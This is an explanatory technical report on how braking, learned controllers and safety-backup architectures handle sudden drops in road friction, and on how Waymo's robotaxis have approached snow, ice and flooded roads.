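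The two-plan controller also took between 80 ms and 4 s to calculate each command, but the car needed one every 50 ms. Dallas and colleagues therefore describe real-time operation as future work. In 4 s, the car would travel 140 m, far past the obstacle.

These contingency controllers all use physical vehicle models, with a separate μ for each plan, and none is learned. To calculate an emergency plan, a neural model like Stanford's would need a plausible history of driving on ice in place of the car's own measurements from the dry road.

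## Braking on a friction jump, and backup controllers

Regulators already test braking when grip changes suddenly. The test is part of *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation covers the brakes of passenger cars and light vans, including anti-lock systems.

### The jump tests

In all the jump tests, the driver presses the brake pedal with full force. In tests where the surface changes during the stop, the anti-lock system must already be releasing and reapplying the brakes when the car reaches the new surface. The grippier surface must have a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.5 and at least twice that of the slippery one.

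| Change of grip | Speed | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | 40 km/h, and again at 80% of top speed (at most 120 km/h) | The controlled wheels do not lock |
| Low to high | About 50 km/h | Deceleration rises to the appropriate value "within a reasonable time", and the car stays on course |
| High on one side, low on the other | 50 km/h | The controlled wheels do not lock |

UNECE allows the wheels to lock briefly in these tests, and for any length of time below 15 km/h. In split-friction tests, the driver may correct the steering by up to 120° in the first two seconds and 240° in all.

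The regulation gives no figure for a brief lock or a reasonable time, although the length of a reasonable time can greatly affect stopping distance. Suppose a car crosses from μ = 0.2 to μ = 0.9 at 50 km/h. If its deceleration rises at once, it stops in 10.9 m. If braking stays at the μ = 0.2 level for another half second, it stops in 16.1 m.

The high-to-low test can also be mild. A drop in friction from 0.8 to 0.4 is enough to meet its requirements, whereas the car in the worked example faces a drop from 0.9 to 0.2. All the tests involve straight-line braking, so they don't show whether a car stays in its lane when a bend turns icy.

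A separate requirement is that the car reach at least 75% of the deceleration that friction allows on uniform surfaces, one with μ of about 0.8 and one with μ of 0.3 or less. Its braking distance can therefore be up to a third longer than the theoretical minimum. At exactly 75%, the 102 m stop on ice in the worked example becomes 136 m. NHTSA tried out the procedure, examined factors that distort the measurement, and compared it with alternatives such as stopping distance.

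UNECE does not specify a control method for anti-lock systems. Any new device counts as one if it performs as well as the annex requires, so a learned brake controller would be subject to the same tests.

### Release, hold, reapply

The motion of a single wheel shows how little time an anti-lock system has:

I dω/dt = FR − T

where I is the wheel's moment of inertia, ω its angular speed, F the braking force from the road, R the wheel's radius and T the brake torque. Take a wheel that carries a quarter of the 1,800 kg car, with R = 0.3 m and I = 1 kg·m². Braking at the limit on dry road takes a torque of 1,192 N·m. On ice with μ = 0.2, the road can balance only 265 N·m of that. The remaining 927 N·m stops the wheel in about 0.07 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.4 m.

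Recovery is slower because only friction with the ice can turn the wheel again. Even if the brake releases completely, a locked wheel needs at least 0.25 s, or 5 m of road, to return to the car's speed. If the system releases the brake after 0.02 s, the wheel has lost 28% of its speed and can recover in 0.07 s.

An anti-lock system manages this without a value for μ:

1. A sensor measures the wheel's speed, and the controller calculates how fast the wheel is slowing down.
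2. If the wheel slows much faster than a car possibly could, the controller releases some of the brake pressure.
3. It holds the pressure while the road brings the wheel back up to speed.
4. It increases the pressure again until the wheel starts to lock, then returns to step 2.

In the example, the hardest possible stop on dry road decelerates the wheel at 29 rad/s². Just after the jump, the deceleration is 927 rad/s², which gives the controller an unmistakable signal. According to *Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (2010), most cars rely on wheel deceleration because they usually can't measure their own speed reliably while the wheels are slipping. In the paper's simulated stop, the wheel began to lock three or four times a second.

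The signal is weaker when grip returns because the wheel only rolls more freely. The controller has to raise the brake pressure until it finds the new limit, and this search causes the delay that UNECE restricts to a reasonable time.

### Learned anti-lock control

The loop finds the peak of the tyre curve by repeatedly going past it. A controller with a target slip could stay closer to the peak, but the best slip depends on the road and, according to *Rubber friction and tire dynamics*, on the car's speed. In *A Data-Driven Slip Estimation Approach for Effective Braking Control*, Crocetti, Costante and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on synthetic data to estimate the best slip, which other control schemes then used as their target. The network estimated it effectively compared with a model-based estimator.

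Reinforcement learning can replace the whole control loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Antilock Braking Algorithm* (2023), from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes a policy trained in simulation on more than 350,000 random tyres. The simulator included brake-system delays and the short time a tyre takes to build up force. The policy is meant to adapt as the tyre's characteristics change, unlike many existing algorithms, which are tuned to one tyre.

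This training is domain randomisation that varies the tyres instead of the roads, so it prepares the policy for a friction jump only if the grip also changes during a simulated stop.

In a Bosch simulation, a learned controller brakes a motorcycle as μ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then returns to 0.8 (Häffner, 2022, *ABS Control for Two-Wheeled Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This ratio would only just satisfy UNECE's rule for cars. The presentation also treats braking as a problem of partial observability, meaning that the measurements don't fully reveal the vehicle's state. On e-bikes, cheap sensors give noisy or delayed speed measurements, so *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for E-Bike Front-Wheel Anti-Lock Braking* (2026) proposes a policy that needs no explicit slip estimate.

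There is little published evidence on stopping distances after a friction jump. The closest figure comes from simulations of an anti-lock controller developed at Loughborough University, which estimates the tyre curve during the stop and sometimes chooses its braking partly to improve that estimate. In tests that included dry, wet, snowy and changing surfaces, it shortened stops by up to 8.5% compared with extremum seeking, which searches for the curve's peak by trial and error. That is the best result across the scenarios, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a jump.

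Learned anti-lock control should be easier to adapt than learned steering, because under full braking the tyres are already at their limit and every wheel measurement contains information about the grip.

### Learning the friction before an emergency

Anti-lock control starts once a wheel slips too much, but automatic emergency braking must decide in advance when to brake. If the system assumes a friction coefficient μ̂, it can wait until the obstacle is one stopping distance away, v²/(2μ̂g). If the true value μ is lower, the car reaches the obstacle at

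v_impact = v √(1 − μ/μ̂)

Even a small overestimate of friction can lead to a significant impact speed because of the square root. When braking from 20 m/s, an estimate 5% too high leads to a collision at 4.4 m/s, and an estimate twice the true value leads to one at 14.1 m/s.

Underestimating friction makes the car brake earlier than necessary. If it estimates μ as 0.4 on a road where μ is 0.8, it starts braking 51 m from the obstacle instead of 25.5 m, about 1.3 s sooner. In that time the driver might have steered away or the vehicle ahead might have turned off. In *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, Sullivan and colleagues at Loughborough warn that drivers may lose trust in such a system and switch it off.

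In their simulation, an estimator that only observed the driver's inputs had too little excitation to estimate the maximum friction well. Their controller therefore makes the tyres work harder on purpose:

1. The controller changes the torque at the rear wheels to bring them close to their predicted maximum force.
2. The front wheels produce an opposing force, so that the total still matches the acceleration the driver wants.
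3. A particle filter with 10,000 guesses compares the measured car and wheel speeds with predictions and updates the four constants of the Magic Formula.
4. When further testing is unlikely to reduce the uncertainty, the controller gradually returns to the driver's inputs.

The controller tests the tyres only if they can supply enough force for both the test and the driver's request. The car's speed must also stay below a calculated limit, above which the car could oversteer.

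Sullivan and colleagues simulated a Jaguar XE on a 400 s drive in which the surface changed nine times between dry, wet and snowy road. In one example, identifying the tyre constants took 0.5 s. The whole test took about 2.5 s, including an adjustable 2 s for the gradual transitions. In one snowy section, the friction estimate settled at 0.284, which was 0.016 below the true value. At 20 m/s, this error would make the car brake for an obstacle about 4 m too early. An overestimate of the same size would make the car hit the obstacle at 4.5 m/s.

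Average power consumption was 10.4 kW, compared with 6.8 kW for the driver alone. Continuous testing would theoretically have taken 247 kW, so the tests need to be off between surface changes.

The controller couldn't always test the friction when a test was needed. After a change from snow to wet road, the driver's demands left too little spare force for a test, and the friction estimate stayed uncertain for up to 25 s, while the car reached about 35 m/s. The simulations covered only straight-line motion. The method would be dangerous in a bend, because a rear tyre at its longitudinal limit has almost no sideways force left.

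After a long drive on one surface, the particle filter's guesses can become so similar that none fits a new surface. Sullivan and colleagues use the car's rain and light sensor to detect a possible change, then spread the guesses out again. This is sensible for rain or snowfall, but the frozen meltwater in the worked example would not trigger a rain sensor.

Even a correct friction estimate applies only to the road the car has already crossed. Suppose the estimate is μ = 0.9, but the last 15 m before an obstacle are icy, with μ = 0.2. A car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking 23 m from the obstacle, the stopping distance for μ = 0.9, hits it at about 14 m/s. Sullivan and colleagues tested the friction estimate and left a complete emergency-braking system to future work.

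### A backup behind the learned controller

If a learned controller can fail on ice, engineers can add a second controller that can override it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, originally developed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. The other two parts are a simpler safe controller and a monitor that switches control between them.

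The monitor needs a safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can still prevent an accident. For a car approaching an obstacle at distance d, a simple safe set is

v² ≤ 2μgd

The learned controller can drive without restriction while the car is well inside this set. When the car gets close to the boundary, the backup takes over and brakes. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can return control to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable again.

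*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to let the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safe use hold, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network itself. On a winter road, one of those assumptions is about friction.

### SL1-Simplex on unfamiliar snow

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *SL1-Simplex*, designed a Simplex system for controlling speed on changing roads, including surfaces for which it has no model. The backup combines traction control with anti-lock braking. It tries to reach a target speed while keeping the slip, here the difference between the car's speed and the speed of the tyre's surface, below a limit:

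|v − Rω| ≤ s_max

The system stores a vehicle model for each familiar surface. From each model, the researchers calculate an ellipse of permitted errors,

eᵀPe ≤ 1

where e contains the errors in car speed and wheel speed, and P is a matrix that depends on the surface. If the model is accurate, the backup keeps any error that starts inside the ellipse from leaving it. The monitor switches to the backup when eᵀPe reaches a threshold below 1 and is still rising. It also switches when the difference between predicted and measured motion becomes too large, which can reveal an incorrect model before the speed error grows.

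The backup controller uses L1 adaptive control, which treats the difference between predicted and actual motion as a disturbance. It filters out rapid fluctuations in this disturbance estimate and subtracts the result from its next command. In a simulated run on grass, the backup held its target speed of 15 m/s, while the same controller without this correction lost control.

Snow was too different from the stored models for this correction to suffice, so Mao and colleagues added a program that learns a new linear model from recent measurements. They tested it with a simulated truck, one fifth of full size, that drove straight from dirt to grass and then onto snow:

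1. The target speed was 12 m/s on dirt and 10 m/s on grass.
2. Seven metres before the snow, the target dropped to 1 m/s.
3. On the snow, the system collected two seconds of data, learned a new model and recalculated the backup controller.
4. The target then rose to 3.9 m/s.

The truck followed the changing targets and kept its slip below the limits. Without the new model, the adaptive controller failed on the snow.

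Staying within the slip limits doesn't show that the tyres had grip to spare, however, because the limits were generous. At the target speeds, they were 31% of the vehicle's speed on dirt, 33% on grass and 69% on snow, while tyre force normally peaks below 20% slip. At 1 m/s, even a fully locked wheel would have satisfied the snow limit of 2.7 m/s.

Slowing from 10 to 1 m/s in 7 m also requires a deceleration of 7.1 m/s². This needs a μ of at least 0.72 even with all four wheels braking, and this truck used only its rear brakes, so it may have reached the snow at more than the intended 1 m/s.

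### Filtering instead of switching

A predictive safety filter changes the learned controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, applied this to a simulated drifting car. A policy proposes how tightly the car should turn, written as a curvature κ_RL, which is one divided by the radius. The filter finds a sequence of curvatures that minimises

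w(κ₀ − κ_RL)² + r Σ(Δκᵢ)²

where κ₀ is the curvature the car will use next, Δκᵢ the change at each later step, and w and r are weights. The predicted path must stay within the track and within what the car can do. A model predictive controller then turns the filtered curvature into steering and rear-wheel force.

The filter runs during training as well as afterwards, so the policy can explore with less risk of leaving the track. In the simulations, the system drifted more accurately than a planner based on model predictive control and needed less computing time.

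The policy also chooses the friction coefficient μ for the drift controller, starting from an initial guess. It receives a reward for following the path, so the value it learns can compensate for other errors in the tyre model and need not equal the true friction. The filter corrects only the curvature, so a wrong friction value can still reach the drift controller if it lies within a fixed range.

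Unlike Simplex, a filter can make small corrections without handing over the whole task. But it has to solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) adds that filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Simplex is limited mainly by the size of its safe set. If engineers can prove safety only for a small set, the backup will often take over unnecessarily.

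### A safe set for the wrong friction

Both designs depend on predicting what the car can still do, which depends on μ. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a stationary queue, its v² is 400. The simple safe set above allows v² up to 1,059 on a dry road with μ = 0.9, but only 235 on ice with μ = 0.2. A monitor that assumes a dry road leaves the learned controller in charge until the queue is 23 m away. If the road is icy, a car that starts braking there reaches the queue at 17.6 m/s, as in the worked example.

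The bend in the worked example leaves even less time. When the tyres touch the ice, the highest safe speed drops from 26.6 to 12.5 m/s. A car at 20 m/s is then outside the safe set, even though its speed and position haven't changed. If the ice continues, no backup controller can keep the car in its lane.

A filter can fail in the same way. At 20 m/s, a filter with μ set to 0.9 permits any turn with a radius above 45 m. If the policy commands a 70 m turn on ice, the filter passes the command unchanged, even though the car can't make a turn with a radius below 204 m.

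A safe set calculated for the lowest possible friction would avoid these errors, but even in summer it would limit the car to a speed that is safe for this bend on ice.

Mao and colleagues recognise that a state inside the safe set for one surface can lie outside the safe set for the next. Their proof requires a minimum time between switches, so that the errors shrink enough before the next change. Designers can enforce this minimum for changes in target speed, but not for changes in the road surface, such as sudden ice.

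To handle a sudden change in friction, the method relies mainly on detecting the new surface ahead. It assumes that the vehicle's sensors recognise the surface accurately, which is why the simulated truck could slow down before the snow. The learning program also runs continuously, so the backup controller can use a new model as soon as there is enough data.

This is workable because the vehicle moves slowly. Until the new model is ready, the system doesn't update its model-based command, because any new command would rely on a model that no longer fits. During a two-second wait, a vehicle travels 2 m at 1 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. Even after two seconds, the calculation gives only 70% confidence that the new model is accurate enough, which is low for a controller meant to provide the guarantee.

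The reply therefore depends on perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds a safety backup to learned perception. This could help if a neural network misreads a visible hazard, but a second program using the same camera image would still get no useful signal from clear ice.

Jäger and colleagues address the problem of a fixed safe set more directly. Their system, tested on a path-following mobile robot, constructs a safe region for the current context during operation and can choose between several backup controllers. It kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults, and it protected a controller trained by imitation. The models behind these regions come from measurements made before deployment, so an icy road would need its own model. The system would also have to select the smaller safe region for ice while the car still has enough dry road to slow down.

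## Waymo's driving on snow and ice

Jäger and colleagues' robot chose between safe regions while moving. A robotaxi operator can make a similar choice for its whole fleet by deciding each day where and when the cars may drive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 large US cities and has logged more than 300 million fully autonomous miles, according to Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026). Most of those cities are warm. In September 2026 Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver, where it regularly snows in winter, so its cars now need to be able to drive on ice or be kept off it.

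### What Waymo says its cars do

The company describes its approach in Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), a blog post from October of that year:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) observe the road, and software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road surface.
2. The car also senses traction as it drives and takes into account how other road users behave.
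3. When it detects lower traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking.
4. It shares the conditions it has found with the other Waymo cars in the city.

These company statements come without friction values, reaction times or stopping distances to check them against. Alaska News quotes Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines calling black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". However, in The Verge's interview *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (2025), a Waymo representative named Chen said the system could handle challenges like black ice, and cited sub-zero temperatures in Austin the previous winter. Both may be right if the car detects the ice through its wheels, which it can do only once it is on the ice.

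Waymo does not publish which parts of its vehicle control are learned. It says that AI recognizes snow and ice, but the response to low traction could come from a neural policy, model predictive control with a lower friction coefficient μ, or hand-written speed limits. Even ordinary anti-lock brakes, which involve no learning, adjust braking when a wheel starts to slip. Waymo's experience on ice is therefore not yet evidence for or against any of the learning methods in the earlier cases.

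Waymo trains and tests its system on roads, on closed courses and in simulation. By October 2025 its cars had covered "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions, less than a thousandth of the 100 million autonomous miles the company cites in the same post. On closed courses, Waymo teaches the system to recognise and respond to a loss of traction on ice. These courses are probably the most relevant part of the programme, because engineers can place ice directly after dry asphalt and repeat the run at different speeds. Waymo doesn't say whether it does this, or how accurately its simulator models sliding tyres.

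### The first car on the ice

Chen said that when a Waymo car meets a slippery patch, it sends the location to the other cars in the fleet. By sharing these reports, a fleet could in principle keep a friction map up to date, which a single car can't do. Svensson and colleagues' truck benefited from this kind of map.

Suppose a Waymo car passes the bend in the worked example every 20 minutes, and meltwater freezes there overnight. If the ice lasts 24 hours and the first car detects it, only the first of 72 cars arrives without a warning. The other 71 can slow down gently on the dry road before the bend.

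The first car to reach the ice still has to detect it, and may fail to. According to Alaska News, Waymo says its cars measure traction under each wheel. But a car that crosses the ice in a straight line at constant speed has too little tyre slip for the grip to be measured. Its "normal" reading could even cause the next car, which may have to brake there, to overestimate the grip.

Warnings can also go out of date. If the shaded bend thaws at noon and freezes again at six, a warning that expires at noon leaves the first evening car unprepared, while one that stays active all day slows cars even when the road is dry. Waymo doesn't say how long its warnings last or how many measurements it needs before issuing one.

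### From the Atlanta ice storm to Alaska

In late January 2026, forecasters expected up to an inch of ice in Atlanta, where Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026) reported Waymo's and May Mobility's plans on Friday 23 January, the day before the ice storm warning took effect. Waymo had not changed its service by that afternoon, but said it would adjust operations to the conditions. May Mobility, whose minivans carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if necessary. Officials asked all drivers to stay off the roads after Saturday evening. These plans don't show whether any robotaxi drove on ice.

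Human-driven services stopped as well. The Atlanta-Region Transit Link Authority's *Winter Weather Travel Advisory* (2026) announced that the Xpress commuter service would not run on Monday 26 January because of the forecast. That evening, as conditions improved, the City of Atlanta's *Winter Weather Conditions and Safety Update* (2026) warned that black ice could remain on bridges, overpasses, shaded stretches and untreated roads.

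This recovery period may be harder for a vehicle controller than the storm, because a car travelling at normal speed on a mostly thawed road meets sudden changes in friction at each remaining patch of ice. Deciding when to resume service is therefore as important as deciding to suspend it.

Over the same winter, Waymo tested cars in snow with people at the wheel. It had started driving in Minneapolis in November 2025, and Waymo (2025) listed Michigan's Upper Peninsula, the Sierra Nevada and upstate New York as earlier test areas for heavier snow. In February, Waymo (2026) said it was validating its sixth-generation system in some of the snowiest US cities. 6abc's *Waymo self-driving cars put to the test during recent snow storms* (2026) describes a company video of a car on a lightly snow-covered street in Philadelphia. According to PhillyVoice, the work there also concerned battery charging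 in the cold and places to pick up passengers between piles of snow, which are obstacles to a winter taxi service but have little to do with grip.

About a dozen supervised Waymo cars had been mapping Denver for five months when Westword reported that the company, which had planned to open there "early in 2026", no longer had an estimated launch date. Denver had less snow that winter than Waymo might have wanted, and Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* describes the season as warm and dry. Waymo replied that its whole fleet had gained experience from lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast. KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026) reports that Waymo tested its newest system in snow in Truckee, California, in April, again with a safety driver.

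Waymo announced on 8 July that driverless rides in Denver would begin within weeks (Metzger, *No-mo drivers*, 2026). The first public passengers rode on 1 September. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* gives Denver's average snowfall as about 56 inches a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in the service. When the service opened, Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow.

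Waymo's winter announcement of 5 November was clearer. Alaska News reports that Waymo validates its system in snowy cities with trained drivers at the wheel, and plans to limit or pause the service in weather for which it hasn't validated the system. These pauses "may last for hours or even days". The cars will also use snow tyres, which can increase the available grip, but they will still have less grip on ice than on dry road.

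Waymo also announced closed-course tests and data collection in heavy snow in Alaska. Testing had begun in Fairbanks by 16 November, according to Herbert's *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* (2026). A specialist sits at the wheel there too (RedState, *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?*, 2026). On 23 November, nearly three months after the Denver launch, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described Waymo's driving in snow as testing.

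### The flooded-road recall

The best official record of a Waymo car losing control because of the weather involves floodwater, not ice. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (18 m/s) speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood then swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

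Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driverless-capable systems. According to the recall filing, a car may slow but not stop after detecting a flood on a higher-speed road, which could lead to loss of vehicle control.

Deep water reduces grip by lifting the car and so reducing the load on its tyres, whereas ice reduces μ. If the body of the earlier 1,800 kg car, 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, is treated as a watertight box, water standing 20 cm above its floor supports 1,620 kg and leaves only 180 kg on the tyres. With μ = 0.6, the tyres can then resist a sideways force of about 1,060 N instead of 10,600 N. A current of 2 m/s against the submerged side pushes with roughly 1,800 N, assuming a drag coefficient of 1, which is enough to carry the car away.

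No steering or braking controller could have held a car in such a current. The mistake came earlier, when the system detected the danger but responded too weakly, like the simulated controller that recognised snow but still took bends too fast. The recall is therefore evidence of how Waymo's system responds to a hazard it has detected. It doesn't show how the system detects ice or controls a slide.

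On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could operate, through weather-related controls and map changes, but this first remedy didn't change that response. According to NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the final remedy was still under development. Nine days later, another empty car got stuck in deep water in Atlanta. Waymo told CBS News that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*).

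The later floods show how the problem developed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, San Antonio | A car detected floodwater, slowed and drove in | Restrictions on places and weather, then a recall |
| 20 May, Atlanta | A car got stuck before any official weather alert | Service paused for about a week |
| 18 November, San Francisco | Cars stopped at flooded streets and blocked traffic | Service paused for a day |
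| 23 November, San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of heavy rain and coastal flooding | Service paused in advance |

The May pauses also covered Nashville and four cities in Texas. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November the cars seemed to be either avoiding the water or unable to drive through it. Stopping is safer than driving into a flood, but it causes problems for the traffic behind the car.

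The Next Web notes that under EU rules an automated vehicle must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of its approved conditions, but on ice even stopping is difficult. From 30 mph (13.4 m/s) on ice with μ = 0.1, a car needs about 92 m to stop in a straight line. If it stops just beyond an icy bend, the next driver, travelling at the same speed, needs the same distance to stop. So the car has to recognise the limit well before crossing it.

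### What crash reports can show

The Los Angeles Times analysed the crash data Waymo reported to NHTSA and found that the vast majority of incidents caused no injuries. This is evidence about harm, but it doesn't identify crashes caused by lost traction, since a long slide may end in a minor collision.

A report that a robotaxi was in a crash on ice would not by itself establish the cause. The robotaxi may have slid into another car, or another car may have slid into it while it was stopped. An investigator would need at least a description of the vehicles' movements to tell which happened, and would need the robotaxi's steering commands, wheel speeds and yaw rate from the seconds before the impact to tell whether its controller made the slide worse.

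Crash reports also miss most near-failures. The car in the worked example barely stays in its lane after crossing 10 m of ice, so there would be no crash to report. To judge how well a controller handles sudden changes in friction, researchers need records of such slides too.

According to Alaska News, Waymo's published safety data run through June 2026 and do not yet include any driving on snow. Steven Waslander, a robotics professor at the University of Toronto, said in February that no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions or freezing rain, though he considered many winter conditions "reasonably manageable".

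### Suspending service

Waymo (2019) opens a post on weather with a family driving lesson, in which the answer to how to drive on ice was "We don't!" This is also sound advice for a self-driving car, because a parked car can't slide off the road. No other measure in the earlier cases protects as well against ice in the middle of a bend. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Smart Cities Dive compares pausing for snowfall to the choice any cautious driver would make.

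The expected number of crashes on ice is

number of encounters with ice × chance of a crash per encounter

Suspending service reduces how often vehicles encounter slippery roads, but not the chance of a crash in each encounter. If suspensions prevent 90% of encounters, they prevent about 90% of the resulting crashes, assuming the remaining encounters are equally dangerous. They also remove 90% of the data for estimating the chance of a crash per encounter.

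Forecasts work best for large storms, so a fleet that follows them will avoid most snow-covered roads. The slippery roads it still encounters are probably more dangerous than average, because the cars will be driving at normal speed. For example, meltwater can freeze under a few trees on a sunny day, when nobody has a reason to suspend the service. The Atlanta flood in May was similar, since the water arrived before the official alert.

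A clean record in so few encounters proves little. If a controller handles n independent encounters without a failure, the data still allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate p of up to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Suppose Waymo's cars have driven 50,000 miles in snow and hit an unexpected icy patch in a bend once every 1,000 miles, or 50 times in total. Even if the cars handled all 50 safely, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters, or 3 million miles of snowy driving. If a trained driver is at the wheel, some of the good outcomes may also be due to the driver taking over.

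The new evidence also doesn't cover freeways. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from them after incidents with emergency vehicles and construction sites, and the company then stopped driving on freeways in every state. The decision had nothing to do with ice, but it means there is currently no way to observe how the driverless fleet handles a slippery surface at freeway speed.

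Closed-course tests could provide the evidence without exposing the public to the risk. At two minutes per run, 3,000 planned friction jumps would take 100 hours of driving. To be comparable with the earlier cases, the results would have to include the friction on both surfaces, the speed at the boundary, the distance from the intended path and every intervention by the driver. Waymo announced the Alaska tests in a single sentence, which mentions closed-course evaluations but gives none of these measurements.
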